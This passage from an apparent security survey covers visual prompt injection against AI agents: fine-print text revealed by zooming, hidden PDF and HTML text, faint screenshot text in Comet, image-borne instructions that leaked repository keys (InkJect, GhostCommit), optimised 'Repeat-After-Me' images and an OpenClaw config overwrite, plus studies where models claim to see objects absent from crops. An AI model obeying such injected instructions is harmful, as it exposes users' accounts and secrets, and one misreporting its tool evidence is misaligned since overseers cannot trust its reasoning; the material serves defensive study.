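In the first of these settings, a filter that checks only the overview finds no legible text. When the model zooms, the text enters the context in an image the filter never examined. The developer could run the filter on the full-size original instead, but would have to avoid shrinking it, for example by splitting it into nine tiles of 1,280 by 720 pixels. Even that would miss anything that changed on the page afterwards, or that appeared only after the model's own code had altered the picture. Checking every image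 a tool returns is simpler, and Anthropic's classifiers for tool output should cover zoomed regions as well as screenshots.

Claude zooms in when it can't read something, such as a file name or a button label. An attacker could therefore put an instruction in fine print beside a detail the task requires, such as an invoice total. Someone sitting close to the monitor could still read the text. Developers can turn zoom off, but Anthropic recommends using it to fix clicks that miss small targets.

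### Replacing crops with random ones

An attacker who controls a crop gains little if the model ignores it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, an August 2026 audit by Wang, Peng and colleagues, tested how much returned crops affect the answer. They ran six open models on five sets of questions about small details in large images: V\*, HR-Bench at 4K and 8K resolution, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite. They used three interventions, each changing a smaller part of the process than the one before.

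The first experiment compared each model with and without its tool. The tool's effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points, for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite, to a gain of 21.3, for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe. The second experiment let the model call its tool as usual but replaced every returned crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the same image. The results below are for the 191 multiple-choice questions in V\*.

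| Model | Accuracy without tool | With real crops | With random crops | Calls per question, real and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 and 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 and 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 and 6.5 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 and 0.1 |

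The same split appeared on the other benchmarks. Mini-o3 lost at least 50 points on each, while DeepEyes and Thyme stayed within 1.6 points of their normal scores. DeepEyes requested a crop for nearly every question and did about as well with the wrong one. But Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so there was almost nothing to replace, and its score is weak evidence of how it handles a bad crop.

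Part of the collapse came from runs that ended without an answer. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often detected that the crop did not match their request and called the tool again, and on V\* Mini-o3 reached its 12-call limit in 84.8% of runs. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, but Mini-o3's rose only from 23.6% to 36.6%. Failure to answer therefore accounted for most of Qwen3-VL-8B's loss but only a minority of Mini-o3's.

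The score also depended on the type of bad image. With plain black crops, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, and in one example it attributed the black image to a technical fault and answered from the original picture. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models handle obvious corruption but that plausible crops fool them. That doesn't quite fit their results, since crops of coloured noise, which look nothing like a photograph, cut the 8B model's score to 28.8%.

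### Measuring what one crop contributes

In the third intervention, Wang and colleagues replaced a single crop and left everything before it unchanged. They stopped the model at that point, added the marker that opens an answer, and read off the probability of each option. From these they computed the gap

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{most likely wrong option})$$

before the call, after the real crop and after a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the rise with the real crop minus the rise with the random one:

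$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{random}} - g_{i-1})$$

Suppose the gap is 0.2 before a call, 0.8 after the real crop and 0.5 after a random one. The real crop raised the gap by 0.6 and the random crop raised it by 0.3, so the VEG is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The subtraction removes any confidence the model gains just from making a call.

On V\*, random crops raised DeepEyes's gap nearly as much as real crops did, by an average of 0.359 compared with 0.412. The difference between the two, the VEG, was 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, real crops raised the gap by 0.200 and random ones by 0.001, a VEG of 0.199. However, 64% of the Qwen model's calls came when its gap was already above 0.95 and no crop could add much. On its other calls, the average VEG was 0.55.

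Mini-o3 averaged only 0.063, even though it lost the most when every crop was random. Replacing every crop also makes the model search repeatedly, while replacing one leaves the rest of the run intact. Wang and colleagues classed a V\* run as well calibrated if the model started out unsure, at least one crop had a VEG of 0.01 or more, and the model stopped calling the tool once it was confident. 45.0% of Mini-o3's runs met these criteria, compared with 20.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.9% for DeepEyes. The well-calibrated runs accounted for most of the accuracy gain from the tools.

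An attacker would therefore have the most influence over models that use their crops well, when those models are unsure. The audit also shows an easy way to sabotage a model. Useless crops more than quadrupled Mini-o3's calls, which the operator pays for, and often left it with no answer.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues doesn't show how often an attacker could obtain a chosen wrong answer, because the corruption was random. A random crop usually shows something irrelevant, which the model may notice. A forged invoice total could do more damage, because it would match the request and give the model no reason to look again. However, Wang and colleagues replaced every crop, as an attacker who controlled the tool could. The author of a web page controls only part of the screen, and a suspicious model can look elsewhere. The accuracy figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit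 on what an attacker could achieve. All six models are also small and open, and closed commercial models may behave differently.

### Models that misreport the crop

DeepEyes' stable accuracy may not mean that it is safe from hostile crops. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November study by a different team from ScaleGuard's, gives a less reassuring explanation. The researchers replaced each model's first crop on V\* with either a correct crop, centred on the object, or a random crop without it. A second AI model then judged whether the model's next passage of reasoning claimed to see the object. Four human annotators checked a sample and agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the replaced images.

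| Model | Denied an object that was in the crop | Claimed an object that was not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTWI, the team's own model | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes also reported the object as present in 98.0% of completely black images. On 88.0% of questions, it had already stated or implied an answer before the first crop arrived, and it kept that answer 95.2% of the time. CodeV had the opposite bias and usually answered that the object was absent, even though its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region.

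Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims about the crop rose from 51.7% to 100%. They argue that the model could earn the reward while ignoring what the tool returned, because training rewarded only correct answers and many of the questions needed no zoom.

They therefore trained FaithTWI on questions that the current model answered more accurately when given the correct crop. They rechecked this during training, because a question that needs a zoom at first may not need one later. A separate reward favoured answering without the tool when the model could do so reliably. When the first crop showed the wrong region, the finished model zoomed again in 92.4% of cases. Without a first stage of training on 1,000 worked examples, the rate of false claims was 96.3%.

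This clearly improves reliability, but it may not improve security. A model that answers from the overview and doesn't use its crops is hard to mislead through them, though an attacker can still target the overview. If a model reads its crops accurately, it will also read a forged total accurately. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models detect that an object is missing, which is much easier than detecting a convincing fake.

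Methods for recovering from bad crops have the same limit. Wei and colleagues trained ZoomLynx on its own failed zooms, with a stronger model supplying the correction. In one example, a forced first crop showed only water, and the agent then found the bridge it needed and counted its arches. A plausible forged crop would not prompt the agent to look again.

Li and colleagues instead run a question several times, discard the runs in which the model was least sure of its words, and take a vote among the remaining answers. Runs in which confidence rises between requesting a crop and answering get more weight. This makes sense for accidental errors, since a blurred or irrelevant crop tends to leave the model unsure. But a forged total in clean, large type could raise the model's confidence, which might give more weight to the runs in which the model reads it. Li and colleagues designed the method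 for natural mistakes and did not test it against an attacker.

### Harmful requests after an image-tool exchange

*When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) measured jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The study sent 202 harmful questions with images to several open models. In the main condition, the model solved a harmless visual puzzle, called an image tool and received its output before it got the harmful question. Another AI model judged whether the final answer was unsafe. One result could easily be mistaken for evidence that image tools make models safer against hostile crops.

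For Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate was 36.1% when the user asked directly and 23.8% after the image-tool exchange. When the researchers replaced the tool's output with an unsafe-looking picture, the rate was 26.2%, a difference of only five questions. A blank or noisy replacement gave 25.7%. A text-only version of the earlier turn, with no returned image, brought the rate back to between 35.6% and 38.1%. The reduction seems to come from the exchange itself, whatever the returned image showed. The rate also fell for the other six models in the comparison, by between 6.9 points (Llama-4-Scout) and 23.2 points (Gemma-3-12B).

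These figures measure jailbreaking, not injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and openly asks for something harmful, so the question is whether the model refuses its own user. An injected instruction may look routine, such as a request to change a supplier's bank details, and is wrong because an outsider wrote it. Greater caution about dangerous topics gives a model no particular reason to refuse it. The harmful request also came from the user in a later turn, not from the unsafe-looking picture.

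### Instructions inside a crop

There is little direct evidence on injection through crops. Tian and colleagues wrote in May that earlier work had left the adversarial safety of "thinking with images" largely unexplored. Their experiment, the random-crop audit, and the wrong-crop study all altered what an image tool returned, but none tested whether the model would follow an instruction inserted into that output.

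A direct test would place text on a page that is illegible in the overview and readable after a zoom, then give an agent an ordinary task nearby. The chance of harm would split as it did for resized images, with an added factor for whether the agent zooms in at all:

$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{zoom}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{zoom}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{read})$$

The arithmetic above applies mainly to the second factor, which should be high for 12-pixel letters in a full-resolution crop. The first depends on how often the task leads the agent to that part of the page, so a test that instructs the agent to zoom would overstate the risk. The third may differ from the rate for text in an overview, because the model requested the crop to look for relevant content. An experiment could test whether this makes the model more likely to obey the text by showing the same words at the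 same legible size in an overview and in a crop.

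## Text recognition and document images

An agent can call a separate optical character recognition (OCR) engine, which returns the words in a picture as plain text, or the vision-language model can read them directly from the picture. The method affects what information the model has about the words and how likely it is to follow instructions in them.

### From pixels to a string

A typical OCR engine works in stages. It finds the areas that contain text, splits them into lines, recognises the characters and joins the lines in what it takes to be reading order. Many engines first sharpen the contrast by turning each pixel black or white, depending on which side of a threshold its brightness falls. Suppose a scan has a background brightness of 250, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a line of text at 244. Most people would see a blank strip. With a threshold of 247 for that part of the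 page, the engine computes

$$b(x) = \begin{cases} \text{black} & \text{if } I(x) < 247 \\ \text{white} & \text{if } I(x) \ge 247 \end{cases}$$

where $I(x)$ is the brightness at pixel $x$. The strip becomes black letters on white, as easy to recognise as a headline.

Suppose the bookkeeper's scanned invoice has a printed total in a box, a driver's note in blue pen, and a line like this at the foot of the page. The OCR engine returns a string with three lines of text. The string doesn't record that the total was in a box, that the note was in pen, or that the bookkeeper couldn't see the last line. Some engines also return each word's position, which roughly indicates its size, but many applications pass on only the string. In the model's context, the string consists of the same kind of tokens as the bookkeeper's request, and the results from Ye and colleagues suggest that a label would do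 little to distinguish it.

When the model reads the picture itself, a vision encoder converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the text. The numbers preserve at least some information about colour, size and position. The model could treat tiny or pale writing as suspicious, but it may not.

### Words that never appear on the page

Many documents also store their words separately from their appearance. A PDF usually has a text layer for searching and copying, and a web page has its source code. A program that extracts this stored text can pick up words that readers cannot see because they are in the background colour, beneath a picture or beyond the edge of the page. On the code-hosting site GitHub, text in an HTML comment does not appear on the displayed page, but an agent that downloads the raw text receives it. VPNCentral's *GitHub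 comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used GitHub titles, issue descriptions and comments to make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak keys.

| Where the attacker puts the words | Text-layer extractor | OCR engine | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text layer, in exactly the background colour | Reads them | Cannot see them | Cannot see them |
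| In the text layer, beneath a picture | Reads them | Cannot see them | Cannot see them |
| In the text layer, in a faint colour | Reads them | Often reads them | Often reads them |
| Inside a picture | Misses them | Reads them | Reads them |
| Inside a picture, at a slant | Misses them | May miss them | Often reads them |

A developer can find some hidden text by comparing a document's text layer with an OCR transcript of the displayed page. Words that appear only in the text layer are probably invisible to a human reader. This check misses faint text, because both versions contain it.

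### Faint text in Comet screenshots

In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet's assistant let users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib placed instructions in pale blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant picked up the instructions and followed them, using its browser tools. An assistant like this works inside the user's logged-in accounts, so a successful attack could reach their email or bank.

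Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR but could not confirm it because Comet's code is not public. If Comet used OCR, Perplexity could have filtered the extracted text or marked it as untrusted, whereas a model that reads the screenshot directly produces no intermediate text to check.

The disclosure gives no success rate and does not name the underlying model, so it shows only that the attack was possible. Brave also competes with Perplexity, which gives it a reason to publicise Comet's flaws. *Agentic Browser Security*, an earlier post about Comet by Chaikin and Sahib, said that Brave was building its own browsing agent. However, the October post calls the problem systemic and describes agentic browsing in general as inherently dangerous.

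The same post covers Fellou, another AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones as soon as the user asked it to visit the page. A filter that detects only hidden instructions would have missed them.

### Images in code repositories

In July 2026, the AI security company DeepKeep announced an attack it called InkJect. Davison (2026) reported in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that the attacker puts an image containing instructions in a public code repository and waits for a developer to point a model there. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. Without mentioning it, the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access to the site.

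DeepKeep named four models as vulnerable: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. It said success varied between them but published no figures. It also found that slanting text or distorting its perspective defeated scanners that run OCR on an image and check the transcript for attacks, while the models still read the text correctly. NVIDIA likewise warns that OCR-based guardrails are becoming ineffective as models read images directly. According to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes*, Cisco's researchers found that models can follow text too degraded for people to read.

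DeepKeep also listed white text on a white background as a technique that leaves the words "fully legible" to the model. That can't be literally true of an ordinary image, because letters in exactly the same white as the background would leave no trace in the pixels. The letters must have been slightly off-white, or the model must have read the words from somewhere else in the file.

GhostCommit, an attack from the academic ASSET Research Group, also dates from July 2026. It began with a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, that added an image containing instructions and an AGENTS.md file, where projects list conventions for coding agents. The file told agents to derive a constant from the image. Some time after the project accepted the change, a developer asked an agent to write a routine module. The agent read the conventions, opened the image and followed its instructions,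 copying the project's secret keys into the new code as a list of numbers. Automatic scanners did not recognise the numbers as secrets, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attacker could then read the keys in the public code.

The image helped the attack get past the AI reviewers because they didn't look inside it. *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, from Cyber Security News, reports that two reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged the theft instruction as highly severe when it was in plain text. They did not flag the version that split the attack between a text file and an image. The text file also told the agent to trust the image, so GhostCommit does not show that an agent would obey an image it found by chance.

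Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the attack's success depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Sonnet read the same instructions and refused, and every other model the team tried in Claude Code also refused. The coding tool controls which files to load and which conventions to trust, so its maker can reduce the risk without waiting for a better model.

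The ASSET team also built a reviewer that uses a language model to inspect image files. Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub* reports that, in a trial, the reviewer blocked 79 of 80 variants of the attack and raised no false alarms on 30 legitimate pull requests. That is a good result, though 30 pull requests are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

Brave reported its finding to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it three weeks later. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about InkJect, and the ASSET team notified the affected vendors. Brave's post, Davison's article and Malwarebytes' report include no reply from any of the companies notified.

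### The same command as text and as an image

The best controlled comparison suggests that hidden commands are generally less dangerous in images than in text, although DeepKeep's technology chief, Yossi Altevet, said that the company had manipulated models that refuse a text attack "simply by placing the instruction within an image". In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (November 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave six models the same 191 documents as text and as page images, with the same commands hidden in both. They asked the model a question with each document and instructed it, in the system prompt, to treat the document as untrusted.

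The researchers tested commands to append a marker to the model's answer, to put the answer and marker in a particular format, and to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. For each kind of command, the table gives the attack success rate when it was presented as text, followed by the rate when it was presented as an image.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
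| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |
| Average | 63.0% → 9.6% | 66.3% → 13.3% | 27.3% → 13.2% |

Commands succeeded less often in images in every cell, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini still obeyed about half of the appending and formatting commands. Qwen resisted these but replaced its answer in 78% of image trials, so a test with only one kind of command would have ranked the two models wrongly. Haiku rarely obeyed commands in either form, so its rate had little room to fall.

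Turning pages into images has been suggested as a defence, and how much it lowers models' scores depends on the question. On the documents' original questions, all six models kept at least 93% of their text scores. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen kept only 62% and GPT-5-nano 89%.

### What happens when OCR turns the image back into text

Liu and colleagues also compared the two routes directly by giving 89 documents to Qwen in three forms. Qwen carried out the appending and formatting commands 70.96% of the time when given the original text, 1.11% when given page images, and 41.80% when given OCR transcripts of those images.

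Adding an OCR step could therefore make an agent much easier to hijack, even though the page has not changed. This result comes from tests of one small open model with harmless commands, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Correcting recognition errors in the injected passage increased obedience by only 3.33 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, so these errors were not the attacker's main obstacle.

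### Commands that models read but did not follow

A model may ignore a command in an image because it can't read it, or because it reads it and carries on with the user's task. Only the second would be a sign of resistance. Liu and colleagues therefore asked three of the models to copy out the injected passages in 90 of the documents without acting on them.

| Model and command in an image | Copied it out | Obeyed it |
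|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 66.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 72.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 51.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 97.8% | 57.8% |

When the researchers left the pages unchanged but had the user permit whatever operation the document requested, Gemini obeyed every appending and formatting command in both text and images, and Qwen obeyed far more of the image commands than it had without that permission. Many of the failed commands were therefore legible. Failure to copy a command doesn't prove that the model couldn't read it. In 89 of 90 text trials, Qwen obeyed the replacement command instead of copying it out.

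Legibility still matters. Enlarging the font or raising the resolution increased Qwen's compliance with the replacement command by more than 25 points. A developer could use blurrier pages as a defense, but Qwen also answered ordinary questions worse at the coarsest setting.

### Trying several commands

Most of these tests used commands that the researchers fixed in advance and placed inside the document's text. Qwen was much more vulnerable when the command had a page to itself and referred to the user's question. Under these conditions, it appended an ordinary phrase exactly as instructed in 51% of image trials.

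The researchers next wrote 16 versions of each command and ranked them by their success on 30 documents. They tried the best eight on 60 other documents and counted an attack as successful if any of the eight worked. For Qwen, the gap in appending success between text and images shrank from 37.4 points with one attempt to 3.3 with eight, and formatting reached 100% success in both forms. Gemini showed the same pattern for appending and formatting, but replacement still succeeded less often with images than with text. For GPT-5-nano, the gap remained significant for all three operations.

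This search needed only black-box access. It best represents an attacker who can try repeatedly, for example by posting eight product listings and waiting for agents to read them. An attacker who can submit only a single invoice would do worse.

### Where the model holds a command

Qwen's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could also examine where the model stored a command. They prevented the rest of the input from drawing on the positions that held the injected passage. When the passage was given as text, the model stopped obeying the command. When it was given as an image, the rate of exact success at appending fell only from 53.1% to 46.9%, and it reached zero only when they blocked the whole page.

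The vision encoder had already spread the command into its representation of the rest of the page, so masking a suspicious region inside the language model would come too late. Blacking out the region's pixels before the image reaches the encoder should work better, if the developer knows where the region is.

### Repeat-After-Me

The models in that comparison were mostly small, and all the commands were harmless. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked larger models with more serious goals. Earlier visual injections usually described what the attacker wanted done, so the model had to give that request priority over the user's. Chen and colleagues instead showed the model how its reply should start. The image contained either the tool call they wanted to trigger or the beginning of a sentence that the secret they wanted to extract would naturally complete. The model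 could produce this opening and then answer the user's question, so it did not have to choose between the two tasks.

A second language model then revised the wording based on the target's replies. The attacker controlled only the image but could query the target up to 1,600 times and, in the main tests, knew the user's question. Each of the 100 trials used a different document. The table compares this attack with plain-language instructions in the style of *VPI-Bench*.

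| Target model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, Repeat-After-Me | Private data, Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 85% | 82% |

A tool call counted only if the model used the exact function and arguments that the attacker had chosen. The change of wording accounted for less of the attack's success on the best-defended models. Without repeated revisions, it achieved 4% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5, slightly below the plain instruction's result on GPT-5.5. The revisions accounted for most of the remaining rise to 47%, so a test with a few fixed images would have made both models look safe.

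The attack succeeded less often when the attacker knew less about the target. Reusing the finished wording in another document, with a different user question, cut success from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini. Injections developed against Claude worked in 20% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

Faint text also worked less well than the Comet case might suggest. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast until the injected line almost matched the page, the attack's success rate fell to zero on Claude and GPT-5.5 but stayed at 77% on Gemini.

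### Text and image together in OpenClaw

Chen and colleagues also simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker was an ordinary member of the channel who could send messages and images. OpenClaw's system prompt forbids the model to follow instructions in outside material, and the software wraps messages from strangers in warnings. The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite one of its own configuration files, which it loads into its system prompt every time it starts, and to do so without posting anything that might alert a person.

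| Target model | Text alone | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

A language model repeatedly revised the text-only attack and built up fake conversations to gain the agent's trust, so that attack was not a weak one. The combined attack used simpler text, which imitated the end of the untrusted section so that what followed seemed to come from the agent's owner. The researchers optimised the image to go with this text. They did not report a rate for the image alone in this set-up, so the 90% applies only to the image and text together.

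They then sent one of these images and a text message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed its configuration file and, after another message, downloaded and ran a malicious script. This shows that the attack can work outside the simulation, but a single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate for real agents.

In all these experiments on commercial models, the image was part of the user's message. Chen and colleagues did not test images returned as tool output, which is how screenshot and crop calls usually deliver them. They expect the attack to be less effective there because developers train models to give tools less authority than users. The percentages therefore apply best to documents that users upload or pictures that people post in a chat.

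### Giving the model a transcript as well

Chen and colleagues also tried OCR as a defence. GPT-5-mini transcribed each image, and the target model received the transcript along with the image. Some versions removed suspected injections from the transcript or added a warning. The table gives attack success rates for tool calls.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
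| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Transcript with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The researchers developed the images against unprotected models, so these rates apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. It is still surprising that a transcript helped, because Qwen obeyed far more often when Liu and colleagues replaced its page images with transcripts. The warnings may explain much of the difference. Adding one to the cleaned transcript cut the attack's success rate on Gemini from 46% to 16%, and placing the full transcript between two warnings lowered it further, even though that transcript contained the attacker's words. The cleaned transcript omitted those words, but the model could still read them in the image.

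## Object detectors, screen parsers and misplaced clicks

A text recogniser copies words from the image. Other perception tools return claims about the image, such as that a region is a button, that the room contains no vase, or that the Approve button is at a particular point. If such a claim is false, an agent can press the wrong thing without having read any instruction.

### From screenshot to click

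An object detector usually returns a confidence score with each name and box. A screen parser returns a list of the elements in an interface, each with a name and box. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, studied nine phone agents and found two ways of building this list. Some agents run text recognition and an icon detector on the screenshot, then match words to icons by position. Others read the view tree, Android's record of the type, position and identifier of each element on the screen. A grounding model takes a screenshot and a description, such as "the Approve button", and returns a point without using a list. Many vision-language models now do this without a separate grounding model.

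Suppose the bookkeeper's display is 2,560 by 1,440 pixels and the application halves each dimension before sending the screenshot. Entry 14 in the parser's list is a button labelled "Approve", with corners at (450, 300) and (530, 330). The model chooses entry 14. The application then finds the centre of the box and scales it back up to the display:

$$(X, Y) = \left(\frac{W}{w}\cdot\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\ \frac{H}{h}\cdot\frac{y_1+y_2}{2}\right) = (980, 630)$$

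Here $W$ and $H$ are the display's dimensions, and $w$ and $h$ are the screenshot's. The operating system delivers the click to the top window at that point, and the browser passes it to the topmost element there. The click contains only two coordinates and doesn't record that the model meant to press "Approve".

| Step | What it produces | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the display | Hostile software changes the picture before the model gets it |
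| Screen parser | "14: button, Approve" and a box | A fake button gets its own entry, or a label goes with the wrong box |
| Model's choice | Entry 14, or a point | The model picks a similar icon nearby |
| Conversion | (980, 630) | The point is slightly off and falls on a neighbouring button |
| Click | An action on whatever is at that point | A new window or an invisible layer now covers the button |

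### Errors on a clean screen

Some of these errors happen without an attacker, though the best models now make far fewer of them. *GroundAnything* (2026) and *GroundingPI* (2026) both report that GPT-6 Astra scores 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find small targets in professional software. *GroundingPI* also reports scores of 97.88% on the easier ScreenSpot-V2 and 86.70% on OSWorld-G. Small open models do much worse. The two introduced in these papers score 76% and 66% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

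*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark from November, is the best test of the perception errors that remain. It has 544 questions that most people can answer quickly, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four variants right on four tries each. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Extra reasoning helped much less on questions with images than on text questions.

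Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some leading model had already got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary screens should be lower. People scored 90.8% on the original question in each group. Other tests are harder. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best of eight models got 65.6% of questions right at least once in three tries. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced, solved 9 of 85 visual tasks (about 11%), while people averaged 96.1%. An agent that takes hundreds of screenshots a day will therefore misread some of them, so a developer can't assume that a wrong click means an attack.

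### Trust in a tool's report

A wrong report from a tool does harm only if the model relies on it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, June 2026) measured how tool output affected the answers of an agent running on Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, with six perception tools. The researchers made the agent choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. The other 78.3% had neither effect.

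The team then sampled 1,000 calls and had a vision-language model judge whether each output was correct. It considered 802 of them checkable. In 309 of these, the agent had the right answer before the tool returned a wrong output. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those 309 calls, or 13.9%. However, the judging was unreliable, as two separate runs disagreed on 35% of the calls about whether the output was checkable, whether it was correct, or both. Liu and colleagues therefore call the 13.9% a rough estimate. Some of the 43 answers might also have changed after an extra turn regardless of what the tool returned.

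*ToolGate* provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. It took photographs known to contain a named object and replaced the detector's output with a line of text. When the text correctly reported the object, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the text falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.142, even though the model still had the photograph as input. This effect is much larger than 13.9%, probably because the false report directly contradicted the correct answer, whereas many ordinary tool errors concern details that hardly matter to the question.

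Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted what it saw raised the figure to 0.461, so on average the model still favoured the false report. The instruction did almost no harm when the report was true, but the experiment had no cases in which the detector was right and the model's own view was wrong. Those cases are the reason for having a detector, and a model given this instruction would presumably do worse on them.

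To remedy this, the team proposes a small classifier that decides whether each tool call is worth making. It reads the conversation so far and the proposed call, but not the image or the tool's output. On Qwen3-VL-30B, it cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question while average accuracy stayed about the same. Fewer calls give an attacker fewer chances to supply a false report, but the classifier can't detect one. It was also trained to identify useful calls using data from ordinary runs, with no tampering.

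### Training a model to check its tools

Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, tried to teach models to check a tool's output after receiving it. Their method, ReVISE, starts with worked examples of five kinds:

- The tool is right, and the model confirms its output before answering.
- The tool returns the wrong object, and the model calls it again with a better description or tries another tool.
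- The tool fails, and the model relies on its own view.
- The model uses no tool and confirms its first answer.
- The model uses no tool, finds a mistake in its first answer and corrects it.

Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards for correct answers, the right format and accurate boxes. Another reward gives +1 if the model writes "re-examine" and answers correctly, −1 if it writes the word and answers wrongly, and 0 if it doesn't use the word. This is a crude measure of whether the model checks the tool, since it can get the point by writing "re-examine" on an easy question where the tool was right. The reward still seems to help, since without it the smaller of the two trained models scored 58.60% instead of 63.89% on BLINK-HARD, a difficult test of visual perception.

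The larger model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 73.15% across nine benchmarks, up from 69.15% before training. It improved most on counting and spatial questions but got worse on some others, falling from 68.10% to 65.19% on visual mathematics. It corrected only some of the errors caused by tools. Cheng and colleagues attributed the remaining failures to cluttered or blurred images, a limited set of tools and a cap on the number of steps.

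These were all ordinary tool errors. The method should help against a false "not detected" message, because the model can compare the message with the picture. It offers less protection against a convincing fake button, because the detector and the model would both identify it as a button. The same is true of a forged total in a crop.

### Decoy icons

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether harmless-looking icons can draw a model's click away from its target. One AI model looks at the screenshot, the instruction and the target's location, and suggests which icons to add and where. A program then picks matching icons from a large collection taken from real interfaces and pastes them in. The icons may not cover the target or look too much like it. If the model being attacked still clicks correctly, the program keeps the most promising version and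 adds more icons, for up to five rounds of three attempts each.

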